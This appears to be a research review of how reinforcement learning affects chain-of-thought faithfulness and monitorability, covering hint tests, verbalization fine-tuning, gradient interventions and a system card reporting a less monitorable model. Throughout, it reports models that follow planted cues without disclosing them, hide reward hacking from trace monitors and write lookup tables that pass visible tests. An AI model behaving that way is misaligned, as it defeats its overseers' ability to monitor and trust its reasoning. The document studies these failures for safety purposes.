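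Before 2026, the main evidence about disclosure during RL came from the hint tests by Chen, Benton and colleagues and from *Monitoring Monitorability* (2025), by Guan and colleagues. In *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026), Xiong, Chen and Lakkaraju summarise both as finding that monitorability often improves early in RLVR without being rewarded, then tends to level off or decline with longer training. They call the early improvement a "free gift" and study when it happens.

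They trained two small models, Qwen3-4B and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, with GRPO. Both had already been fine-tuned on long reasoning traces, so the study can only show what RL does after such a cold start. Most runs lasted 800 steps, on mathematics, code, science, instruction following or a mixture. The instruction-following problems had constraints that a program can check. The reward was for correct answers, with a small bonus for the right format.

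To measure monitorability, the team planted misleading hints and had another model, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, judge from each response whether the hint had influenced the answer. The score rewards a monitor for catching real influence and penalises false alarms:

$$\text{g-mean}^2 = \min\!\left(\frac{v}{(p_1 - p_0)/p_1},\; 1\right) \times \sqrt{n_0\, n_1}$$

Here $p_1$ is how often the model gives the hinted answer with the hint, and $p_0$ is how often it does so without the hint. The monitor flags a share $v$ of the hinted runs that give the hinted answer. The share of runs it correctly leaves unflagged is $n_0$ for prompts without the hint and $n_1$ for hinted prompts where the model gave a different answer from the hinted one. If $p_1 = 0.5$ and $p_0 = 0.1$, only 80% of the hinted runs that give the hinted answer needed the hint to do so. If the monitor flags 60% of those that give the hinted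 answer ($v = 0.6$), its adjusted rate is 0.6/0.8 = 0.75. With $n_0 = 0.95$ and $n_1 = 0.9$, the score is 0.69.

This correction for coincidences could matter a lot for the OLMo-3 result. On a ten-option question, a model that is wrong a third of the time would pick the planted answer by chance in about 4% of runs. With follow rates of 19% after SFT and 10% after RLVR, and disclosure rates of 57% and 45%, subtracting 4 percentage points from each follow rate raises disclosure to 72% and 75%, and the decline disappears. The RLVR model probably makes fewer mistakes than the SFT model, so the true correction would be smaller, but Dhoot's post doesn't report one.

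Xiong and colleagues found that the gains depended on the training data. The table shows these gains averaged over both models on tests of science, code and general knowledge.

| Training data | Gain in the first 300 steps | Further gain by step 800 |
|---|---|---|
| All four kinds | 0.15 | 0.09 |
| Instruction following | 0.17 | 0.03 |
| All except instruction following | 0.12 | 0.05 |
| Code | 0.11 | 0.04 |
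| Mathematics | 0.11 | −0.04 |
| Science | 0.06 | 0.00 |

The gain calculation exaggerates the contrast between early and late training. The early gain is the best score in the first 300 steps minus the starting score, and the late gain is measured from that best score. Picking the highest of several noisy measurements would give a positive early gain even if nothing had changed, and it makes the late gain look smaller. The differences between datasets are more convincing because the same calculation was used for every dataset. Training Qwen3-4B on science even made it slightly less monitorable on science questions and much less monitorable on code.

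Instruction-following data helped even when it came last. After 600 steps on the other three kinds of data, the team trained each model for another 600 steps on instruction following alone. The best score was 0.639 for Qwen3-4B and 0.566 for the DeepSeek model, compared with 0.542 and 0.420 for the models that had no instruction-following data. Longer training could explain some of the difference, since the comparison models stopped at 800 steps.

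Better reasoning didn't explain the gains in monitorability. Accuracy rose in most runs, but its correlation with monitorability was weak and changed sign between models and subjects. Training the DeepSeek model on instruction following improved its monitorability but substantially reduced its performance on other tasks.

### Monitorability without more reliance on the trace

These gains are less reassuring because the models don't seem to have come to rely more on their traces. Xiong and colleagues looked at attention, the weights that determine how much each token draws on earlier ones. More monitorable checkpoints attended more to the prompt, both while reasoning and while answering, but their answers tended to attend less to the trace. Their responses were also more predictable in most cases, so RL may have narrowed the model's reasoning to fewer patterns that are easier to monitor.

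Xiong and colleagues warn that this could create a "false sense of monitorability". Instruction-following data trains a model to attend closely to its prompt, which makes the model more likely to mention any hint the prompt contains. But its answer could still come directly from the prompt rather than from the trace, even if the trace looks accurate. Disclosure would then improve without the answer depending any more on the trace.

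Attention is weak evidence about what a model uses, as the team acknowledges, and one of their tests suggests the opposite. They changed the conclusion at the end of a trace and checked whether the answer changed too. Qwen3-4B checkpoints with higher monitorability usually also did better on this test, while results for the DeepSeek model were mixed. But a stronger model had written the traces, and the tested model could pass by copying the last line. The paper therefore gives no good reason to think that RL made the answers depend more on the reasoning, though it doesn't rule that out.

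Two further experiments used mathematics problems and the smaller model. Raising the limit on response length during RL from 4,096 to 8,192 tokens lowered average monitorability from 0.36 to 0.29. Training on hard problems gave 0.21, compared with 0.39 for easy ones. Xiong and colleagues suggest that on hard problems the model succeeds too rarely for RL to produce consistent reasoning patterns.

If that is right, a cold start might improve disclosure indirectly, by making problems easier for the model before RL begins. This explanation would also fit the runs by Yu and colleagues without a cold start, where SR rose most reliably on tasks where accuracy improved a lot. Nobody has tested this by giving the same model different cold starts and then tracking its disclosure.

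### Traces that contradict their own answers

Models that answer questions about images can fail in a cruder way during RL, by reaching one answer in the trace and then giving another. Zhao, Shah and colleagues at Apple tracked this in *On Robustness and Chain-of-Thought Consistency of RL-Finetuned VLMs*. They trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B-Instruct with GRPO, without a cold start, on questions about counting and spatial relations, and sometimes added geometry problems. A judge compared each trace's conclusion with the answer after it, and a response was inconsistent if, for example, the trace concluded B and the model answered C. This is an easier check than whether the reasoning supports the answer, and three judge models agreed well, with kappas from 0.78 to 0.90.

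Accuracy rose during RL, but the share of responses that were both correct and consistent generally didn't keep up. Some correct answers followed traces that supported a different answer. The model evidently didn't take those answers from its stated conclusions, so this gap is stronger evidence of unfaithfulness than a small drop in a judge's rating of quality. However, random variation between runs was large and sometimes had a bigger effect than changing the training data.

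Zhao and colleagues then added text to some training questions, with a 10% chance each of a wrong caption, a correct caption, a wrong start to the trace or a correct start. This made the model much better at ignoring wrong captions, but its traces still grew less consistent with its answers.

Next they changed the reward so that a correct answer earned credit only if the trace agreed with it. Without the added captions and reasoning, accuracy and consistency stayed close together during training, although the model relied too readily on misleading text. With them, training became unstable and often collapsed.

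In one example, the question is what lies between a bowl of hummus and some chocolates. The photograph shows carrot sticks, but the caption mentions celery. A model trained with only the added text described the picture step by step and answered carrot sticks. The model trained with both changes wrote one sentence, copied from the caption, and answered celery sticks.

Copying the caption is an efficient way to satisfy this reward. When the supplied caption is correct, a copied trace is consistent with the answer and the answer is right, so the response earns full credit even if the model ignores the image. The celery trace is consistent with its answer, and its content probably determined that answer. But it presents the caption's claim as a fact about the picture and never mentions the caption, so it would fail a hint test.

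The team also tested finished models that other groups had trained from the same Qwen model. Vision-R1 had a cold start on about 200,000 traces before RL. When the researchers started its trace with a false claim, it tended to follow the claim to a wrong answer. Yet suppressing its reasoning altogether changed its accuracy by less than 2.5 points on each of five benchmarks. SpaceR, whose training also combined SFT with RL, often ignored the false start and answered correctly, leaving a trace that contradicted the answer. SFT alone therefore doesn't determine whether a model follows a false start, and the models' training differed in too many other ways to show what does.

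### What OpenAI reports about GPT-6 Astra

The same concerns apply to much larger models. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (September 2026) for GPT-6 Astra stated that the model was less monitorable than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI had found Astra less likely to include incriminating information in its chain of thought.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports on tests in which nobody asked the model to hide anything. The tests come from Guan and colleagues, whose score Xiong and colleagues adapted for their study. A monitor, GPT-5.6 Sol, reads Astra's trace and answers a question about what Astra did, such as whether Astra changed its answer because of a hint or cheated on a coding task.

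Most of the decline came from shorter traces, which often left out or weakened the evidence the monitor needed. Astra also wrote empty or nearly empty traces more often. When OpenAI compared traces of similar length, several gaps largely closed at longer lengths. That helps explain the decline, but Astra is still harder to monitor in use because it writes less. At medium reasoning effort, it scored lower than its predecessor in almost every test.

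Length did not explain everything. In Patient Opinion, a test with health questions, OpenAI's changes to the prompt shifted Astra's answers, but the reasons in its traces looked independent of those changes. Astra's final answers mentioned the influence more often than its predecessor's did. Someone reading only the trace would have missed an influence that appeared in the final answer.

OpenAI attributes the overall decline partly to a reduced "necessity" for Astra to put its reasoning into words. The toy model would predict this for a model that gets better at answering directly. A change in architecture could have a similar effect. Fortune (2026) reported on Astra's use of looped Transformers, which pass information through the same layers repeatedly and so can do more computation before writing each word. Several safety experts told Fortune they were alarmed, mainly because other companies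 might adopt the design and take it further, not necessarily because it had made Astra harder to monitor.

OpenAI's finding that longer traces are easier to monitor is compatible with the harm Xiong and colleagues found from a higher length limit. OpenAI varied how long finished models reasoned, while Xiong and colleagues varied the limit during training. A model trained under a tight limit can learn clearer habits and still reveal more when it writes more afterward.

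None of OpenAI's figures measures the effect of a cold start. The system card's account of training says that OpenAI's models learn to reason through reinforcement learning and doesn't mention SFT on reasoning traces. The card's monitorability comparison is between two finished models, which may differ in data, architecture and every stage of training. DeepSeek's stage-by-stage scores for R1 don't show how its cold start affected faithfulness either.

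## Training that targets faithfulness directly

An ordinary cold start teaches a model to write good reasoning, and any gain in faithfulness is a by-product. Other methods train for faithfulness directly, either before or during RL. They help show whether a model must imitate coherent traces before it can become more faithful, and whether imitation is enough.

### Fine-tuning a model to disclose cues

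Turpin, Arditi and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Models to Verbalize Reward Hacking in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, added a stage before RL, called verbalization fine-tuning (VFT), that trains a model to say when a cue in the prompt influenced its answer. They used Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, questions from MMLU, and seven kinds of cue, each pointing to a wrong answer. VFT covered only two of these cues. One is a black square next to an option, after example questions in which the square marks the correct answer. The other is a wrong first answer that the researchers force the model to give before asking it to reason from scratch.

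They made the training data in four steps:

1. The model answers each question with and without the cue.
2. If the cue changes the answer and the trace doesn't say so, Claude 4 Sonnet edits the trace that the model wrote without the cue. It changes as little as possible, so that the trace ends at the cued answer and names the cue as the reason.
3. If the cue doesn't change the answer, the researchers pair the cued prompt with the unedited trace from the prompt without the cue.
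4. They add ordinary prompts and responses, which make up a tenth of the data.

Llama almost never disclosed a cue unprompted, so Claude wrote nearly all the disclosures in the data. One example is a question about a state law against buying from companies that do business with Cuba. In the original trace, the model picks C because the law interferes with federal authority. In the edited trace, it notes that its earlier response pointed to B, says this makes it lean towards B, and answers B. The edited trace is artificial, but its disclosure is accurate because the cue did change the model's answer.

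The RL stage then deliberately rewarded the model for choosing the cued wrong answer on 90% of prompts, which contained a cue, and for choosing the correct answer on the rest. All seven kinds of cue appeared in this stage.

For comparison, the team ran the same RL on the original model and on a model that had gone through bias-augmented consistency training (BCT). BCT pairs every cued prompt with the trace from the same prompt without the cue, which teaches the model to ignore cues. To test whether a cue had influenced an answer, the team moved the cue to another option and checked whether the answer changed to match. Undisclosed cue use is the share of all responses that follow the cue without disclosing it. The figures are averages over the five kinds of cue that VFT and BCT did not cover.

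| Training before RL | Disclosure rate before and after RL | Undisclosed cue use before and after RL |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8% → 11% | 9% → 88% |
| BCT | 4% → 1% | 2.5% → 99% |
| VFT | 43% → 94% | 6% → 6% |

After RL, all three models followed the cues at least 99% of the time, so VFT did not prevent cue use. But it largely determined whether a reader could find out that a model had used a cue. VFT lowered accuracy only slightly. On questions without cues, the VFT model scored 63% after RL, compared with 65% for the model that had no extra stage.

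The rise from 43% to 94% happened during RL, which never rewarded disclosure. If RL had reinforced cue-following equally whether or not the trace mentioned the cue, the rate would have stayed near 43%. RL probably favoured traces that mentioned the cue because they led to the cued answer more reliably than traces that worked through the question. The original model seldom mentioned the cue, so RL had few such traces to reinforce.

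The contrast with BCT is the best evidence that coherent traces are not enough for faithfulness. Both methods used clean reasoning from the same model as training data and differed mainly in the examples where the cue had changed the answer. BCT's traces were at least as coherent as Claude's edited ones, yet the BCT model still almost never disclosed the cue after training.

However, the VFT model may have learned during RL to claim influence whether or not a cue affected its answer. Before RL, it claimed no influence in 97% of the cases where a held-out cue had no effect. Turpin and colleagues average this figure with the disclosure rate, so a model that always or never claims influence scores 50%. The average rose from 68% to a peak of 77% during RL, then fell to 57% as the model came to mention the cue nearly every time. If it still disclosed 94% of real influence at that point, it correctly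 claimed none in only about 20% of the other cases. The wording also became less informative. Early on, the model often named both the answer its analysis supported and the cued answer, but later it mostly just reported a hint.

When the cue always decides the answer, always mentioning it is accurate, so cues left out of RL provide a fairer test. In a separate run, Turpin and colleagues left three kinds of cue out of both VFT and RL. The VFT model followed these cues without mentioning them in 15% of responses, compared with 63% for the model without VFT. The cues were still fairly similar to the training ones, and all of them were simple enough to exploit without written reasoning. The team warns that, on harder tasks, traces that discuss exploits might lead a model to find exploits it would otherwise have missed.

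### Could filtering for clean reasoning teach concealment?

Developers usually filter cold-start data in the opposite direction. The Qwen3 team removed traces with clear signs of guesswork, and ReToolSQL removed traces that revealed the teacher had seen the answer. Such filters may remove the disclosure and keep the behaviour. Suppose a teacher model takes a shortcut in 10 of 100 traces and discloses it in 5 of them. A filter that drops those 5 leaves 95 traces, 5 of which contain an undisclosed shortcut. The share of traces with a shortcut falls only from 10% to about 5%, while the share of shortcuts disclosed falls from 50% to zero.

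No one appears to have published a test of whether a student trained on such data learns to conceal. A direct test would be to fine-tune two copies of a model on equal numbers of traces written in response to cued prompts, with disclosures filtered out of one set and left in the other, then give both copies identical RL and compare them on a hint test.

BCT comes closest. Its training prompts contained cues that the traces never mentioned, and the disclosure rate fell from 8% to 4%, then to 1% after RL. But in BCT's examples the cue had no effect on the answer, so leaving it out was accurate. The result shows that a model can still be silent about cues after RL, but not that filtering causes the silence.

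Another part of the worry is that a small amount of bad SFT data can matter after RL. *Countdown-Code* (2026) reports that cheating in about 1% of the SFT traces is enough to prime a model for reward hacking, which means earning the reward without doing the intended task. The experiment does not address whether models hide their cheating.

Filtering is also more likely to teach concealment when the cue that influenced the teacher is still in the student's training prompt. In ReToolSQL, the correct query was in the teacher's prompt but not in the student's, so the student had nothing in its prompt to conceal and learned to write a derivation.

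### Rewarding CIR and SR

A developer can also leave the starting model alone and reward the property directly. Yu and colleagues, whose small sets of traces had raised both CIR and SR, tried this without any traces to imitate. They added one of the two scores to the ordinary reward for a correct answer:

$$R = R_{\text{outcome}} + \alpha\,\text{SR} \qquad \text{or} \qquad R = R_{\text{outcome}} + \beta\,\text{CIR}$$

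For SR, GPT-4o-mini scored every trace during training. To limit the cost, the team had the model being trained write four outputs per question instead of eight. For CIR, the team cut each trace at ten evenly spaced points instead of after every token. Weights of 1 worked best among those they tried.

Rewarding either score generally raised the other too, and final accuracy stayed close to that of ordinary RL. Three more runs with the CIR reward gave similar final accuracy, although the model with the ordinary reward learned faster at first. The team lacked the resources to repeat the SR runs. In the 1.5-billion-parameter model, the CIR reward again raised both scores.

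These results suggest that a model doesn't need expert traces to score well on CIR and SR. However, SFT on the larger sets of expert traces also raised accuracy. The added rewards contain no information about how to do a task, and they did not reliably help the model find correct answers where it started with near-zero accuracy.

If an answer doesn't depend on the trace at all, an outcome reward gives the trace no gradient. SR avoids this problem because it scores the text itself, whether or not the model uses it. CIR can strengthen dependence on the trace only where a few traces already have some effect on the answer. When the answer is the same after every trace and every cut, CIR is zero for all of them, and a constant reward provides no gradient.

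### When training rewards the measure

When training rewards a measure, a model may learn to raise its score without improving what the measure was meant to track. For example, models that read images could satisfy a consistency reward just by copying a caption. A model can similarly raise SR by copying the question into its trace.

Yu and colleagues anticipated this and rescored the traces with SR−, the stricter version. The scores still rose during training, so copying the question can't account for the whole gain. Rewarding SR also raised CIR, which supports the result because CIR depends on the model's own probabilities and not on a verifier. But SR− addresses only copying, and neither score checks whether the steps are correct.

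Another problem with the weighting is that, with $\alpha = 1$, a wrong answer after a self-contained trace gets the same reward as a correct answer after a vague one. Suppose the four outputs for a question cover every combination of correct or wrong answer and self-contained or vague trace.

| Output | Outcome | SR | Total | Advantage in GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answer, self-contained trace | 1 | 1 | 2 | +1.4 |
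| Correct answer, vague trace | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Wrong answer, self-contained trace | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Wrong answer, vague trace | 0 | 0 | 0 | −1.4 |

Training doesn't discourage the output in this group that is wrong but self-contained. If the model never answers correctly, such outputs score highest and their advantage becomes positive.

Some of the traces that Yu and colleagues print look like a result of this kind of pressure. In one puzzle, the task is to find the fewest swaps that make the 0s and 1s in a string alternate. After training with the CIR reward, the model wrote two long lists of apparently invented numbers, beginning 992, 210, 689 and 845, 705, 718. It wrote that it would use the second list to find the minimum, then answered 557, which is in neither list. This trace could easily have a high CIR, since nothing before the last line makes 557 likely. On a similar puzzle,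 the model trained with the SR reward counted 10 swaps for each of two patterns, then answered −1 "because both scenarios require the same number of swaps".

In another trace, a reward-trained model was asked to count the 1s in the binary form of 102,202,527. It wrote out a binary number containing 8 ones but reported 16. The correct count is 17. Since the reported answer is much closer to the correct count than the written number is, the model probably did not get it by counting the digits it wrote.

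A few printed examples can't show how common such traces are, and some of the other examples are better. On a small rotation puzzle, the CIR-trained model correctly wrote out the matrix before and after the rotation. The check on trace quality can't show how common the bad traces are either, because GPT-4o-mini recorded only whether a trace contained concrete steps, explicit calculations and varied wording. The invented lists would probably count as both steps and calculations. Compared with SFT, the rewards increased concrete steps and explicit calculations but reduced varied wording.

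Rewarding disclosure has a related risk. Turpin and colleagues advise against using a monitor of the trace as a training signal, citing Baker and colleagues' finding that models learn to hide their reward hacking under enough such pressure. VFT avoids this pressure because it trains on disclosures before RL begins, and RL never rewards them.

### Changing the update instead of the reward

Jia and colleagues kept the ordinary reward but changed how RL uses it to update the model. After the checker scores a group of outputs, the training code runs them through the model again to compute the update. The team tried four interventions that act only in this step, all meant to discourage the model from getting the answer directly from the prompt.

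The *update mask* stops answer tokens from attending to the prompt. Normally, an answer token gives every earlier token a score, and the model converts the scores into weights that add up to 1. If $z_{ij}$ is the score that token $i$ gives token $j$, the mask sets

$$z_{ij} \leftarrow -\infty \quad \text{for every answer token } i \text{ and prompt token } j$$

If a prompt token has an attention score of 2 and a trace token has a score of 1, their attention weights would normally be 0.73 and 0.27. The mask changes these to 0 and 1. The update then has to make the rewarded answer more likely mainly by improving how the model gets it from the trace. The drawback is that the mask applies only during the update, so the model can attend to the prompt again the next time it writes an output.

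The *gradient mask* removes that mismatch. Answer tokens attend to the prompt as usual, but the training code treats those scores as fixed numbers when it works out how to change the model:

$$\tilde z_{ij} = \text{sg}(G_{ij}\,z_{ij}) + (1 - G_{ij})\,z_{ij}$$

Here $G_{ij}$ is 1 for connections from an answer token to a prompt token and 0 otherwise. The function sg, short for stop-gradient, leaves a number unchanged but blocks gradients from passing back through it. The update can't directly strengthen the answer-to-prompt connections, but it also doesn't weaken the ones the model already has.

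*CoT Gradient* instead restricts which tokens can change the model's weights. A linear layer multiplies its inputs $X$ by weights $W$ and adds a constant $b$. The intervention splits this product in two, using a mask $m$ that is 1 for trace tokens and 0 for all others:

$$Y = (X \odot m)\,W + \big(X \odot (1-m)\big)\,\text{sg}(W) + b$$

The two products add up to the usual $XW$, so the layer's output is unchanged. But $W$ is treated as a constant in the second product, so only the trace tokens contribute directly to changes in $W$. The gradient of the answer loss still flows back through the trace, so training can improve what the trace contributes to the answer. It can't directly train the computation at the answer tokens, though that computation can still change indirectly because all tokens share the same weights.

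The last intervention is *FACT*, short for Faithfulness-Adversarial CoT Training. It makes the prompt less reliable during the update:

1. The training code computes the loss $\mathcal{L}$ and finds the direction in which a small change $\delta$ to the prompt's internal representation would increase it most.
2. It takes a step of size $\varepsilon$ in that direction for every component, $\delta^{*} = \varepsilon\,\text{sign}(\nabla_\delta \mathcal{L})$. With $\varepsilon = 0.05$ and gradients of 0.3 and −2, the changes are +0.05 and −0.05.
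3. It adds $\delta^{*}$ to the prompt's representation, recomputes the loss, and updates the model from there.

An answer that leans directly on the prompt suffers most from this disturbance, while the words of the trace stay the same.

None of the interventions forces the model to put the information it uses into readable words. The internal state at each trace token already draws on the prompt, so a hint can pass from the prompt through those states to the answer without appearing in the text. We can tell whether the hint does appear only by checking the outputs.

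### What the interventions made visible

In the hinted-arithmetic experiment, all four interventions substantially raised the share of traces containing the hinted number, which had been low under ordinary RL. Jia and colleagues also scored how the answer probabilities shifted when they altered the hint. If $K_C$ is the shift from changing it in the trace and $K_P$ the shift from changing it in the prompt, the score is

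$$\frac{K_C - K_P}{K_C + K_P}$$

Shifts of 3 and 1 give a score of 0.5, meaning the trace matters more. The score fell below zero under ordinary RL but stayed near or above zero with the two masks and CoT Gradient. FACT helped less consistently. Only CoT Gradient also made the model much more accurate when the hint was wrong, while the other methods mostly exposed the shortcut without removing it.

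In a second experiment, Gemma 3 models with 4 and 12 billion parameters had to repair a buggy program, and the reward depended only on test cases visible in the prompt. With every method, the models learned to cheat by writing a lookup table of the expected results. The 4-billion-parameter model passed nearly all the visible tests but only about 32% of the hidden ones. After ordinary RL, the traces almost never contained the lookup table. The gradient mask didn't help here either, perhaps because it leaves existing connections intact. The other three interventions made the table appear in the trace much more often, and CoT Gradient did so most reliably.

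This improves monitorability, since anyone reading the trace can spot the table, but it less clearly improves honesty. In the printed example, the three models with a visible table cite problems with edge cases or wrong ranges, introduce "a corrected version", and then write the table. They draft the cheating answer in the trace but describe it as a correction. A final answer copied from a draft in the trace would also score well on the team's own measures, because it is easy to predict from the trace and sensitive to changes in it.

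The strongest result comes from a test unlike the training. Jia and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on mathematics problems without hints, using either ordinary RL or CoT Gradient. They left out the two masks, which need too much computation on long responses. They then planted wrong hints in 1,000 new problems. The two models were about equally accurate without hints and followed the wrong hints about equally often. When the ordinary RL model followed a hint, its traces mentioned the hint less and less as training went on. For the CoT Gradient model, about 90% of its traces when it followed a hint contained the hinted value, and the share that explicitly acknowledged the hint stayed stable.

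None of these experiments included a cold start, so changing the update can improve disclosure without any traces to imitate. Nobody has yet reported whether this change improves disclosure further after a good cold start, or whether it can correct the effects of a bad one.

### Two other meanings of "faithful"

Some methods presented as training faithful reasoning train a different property. *FaithRL* (Gui, Li and colleagues, 2026) defines a trace as faithful if it uses exactly the evidence that the question requires. Its questions involve combining facts from several documents. During RL, a verifier checks whether the required evidence supports each step. When an output has a positive advantage, training reinforces supported steps fully and unsupported steps only partly. When the advantage is negative, training penalizes unsupported steps fully and supported steps only partly.

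A separate part of FaithRL's reward adapts to the starting model. If that model answers 50% of questions correctly and 30% incorrectly, the reward is 0.3 for a correct answer, −0.5 for a wrong one, and 0 for an unnecessary refusal. Compared with earlier RLVR methods, FaithRL reduced wrong answers by 4.7 percentage points on average and increased correct ones by 1.6. FaithRL's idea of faithfulness is close to what trace validity measures. A model that remembers the answer and then cites the right documents would count as faithful, even if the documents didn't influence its answer.

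*Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (Hase and Potts, 2026) uses a definition closer to the hint test, in which a model's trace is faithful if it helps another model predict the first model's answer to a changed question. The method runs a model on the same question with and without a cue. A second model, the simulator, reads the cued question, the trace and the answer, and predicts the answer without the cue. If the prediction is wrong, the first model rewrites its trace until the simulator gets it right, with up to ten attempts. Training then makes the successful traces more likely and the misleading ones less likely, and the cycle repeats for up to six rounds.

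This definition penalises false claims of influence as well as missing ones, which addresses the weakness that VFT developed during RL. The main score is the geometric mean of the share of real influences that the model reports and the share of unaffected answers for which it claims no influence. A model that always claims influence therefore gets $\sqrt{1 \times 0} = 0$. The method raised this score by about 35 points for gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model far larger than those in most cold-start experiments. In a direct comparison, it gained 27 points and VFT gained 5.

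Hase and Potts applied the method to released models that had already finished their ordinary training, so the results don't show whether the gains would survive later RL. The gains are also narrower than the definition suggests. The simulator's accuracy rose by only 2 points when the changed question contained no cue and just asked something closely related. The improvement also did not carry over to cues against an answer, so a model that has learned to disclose a professor's support for B may still leave out a professor's doubts about B.
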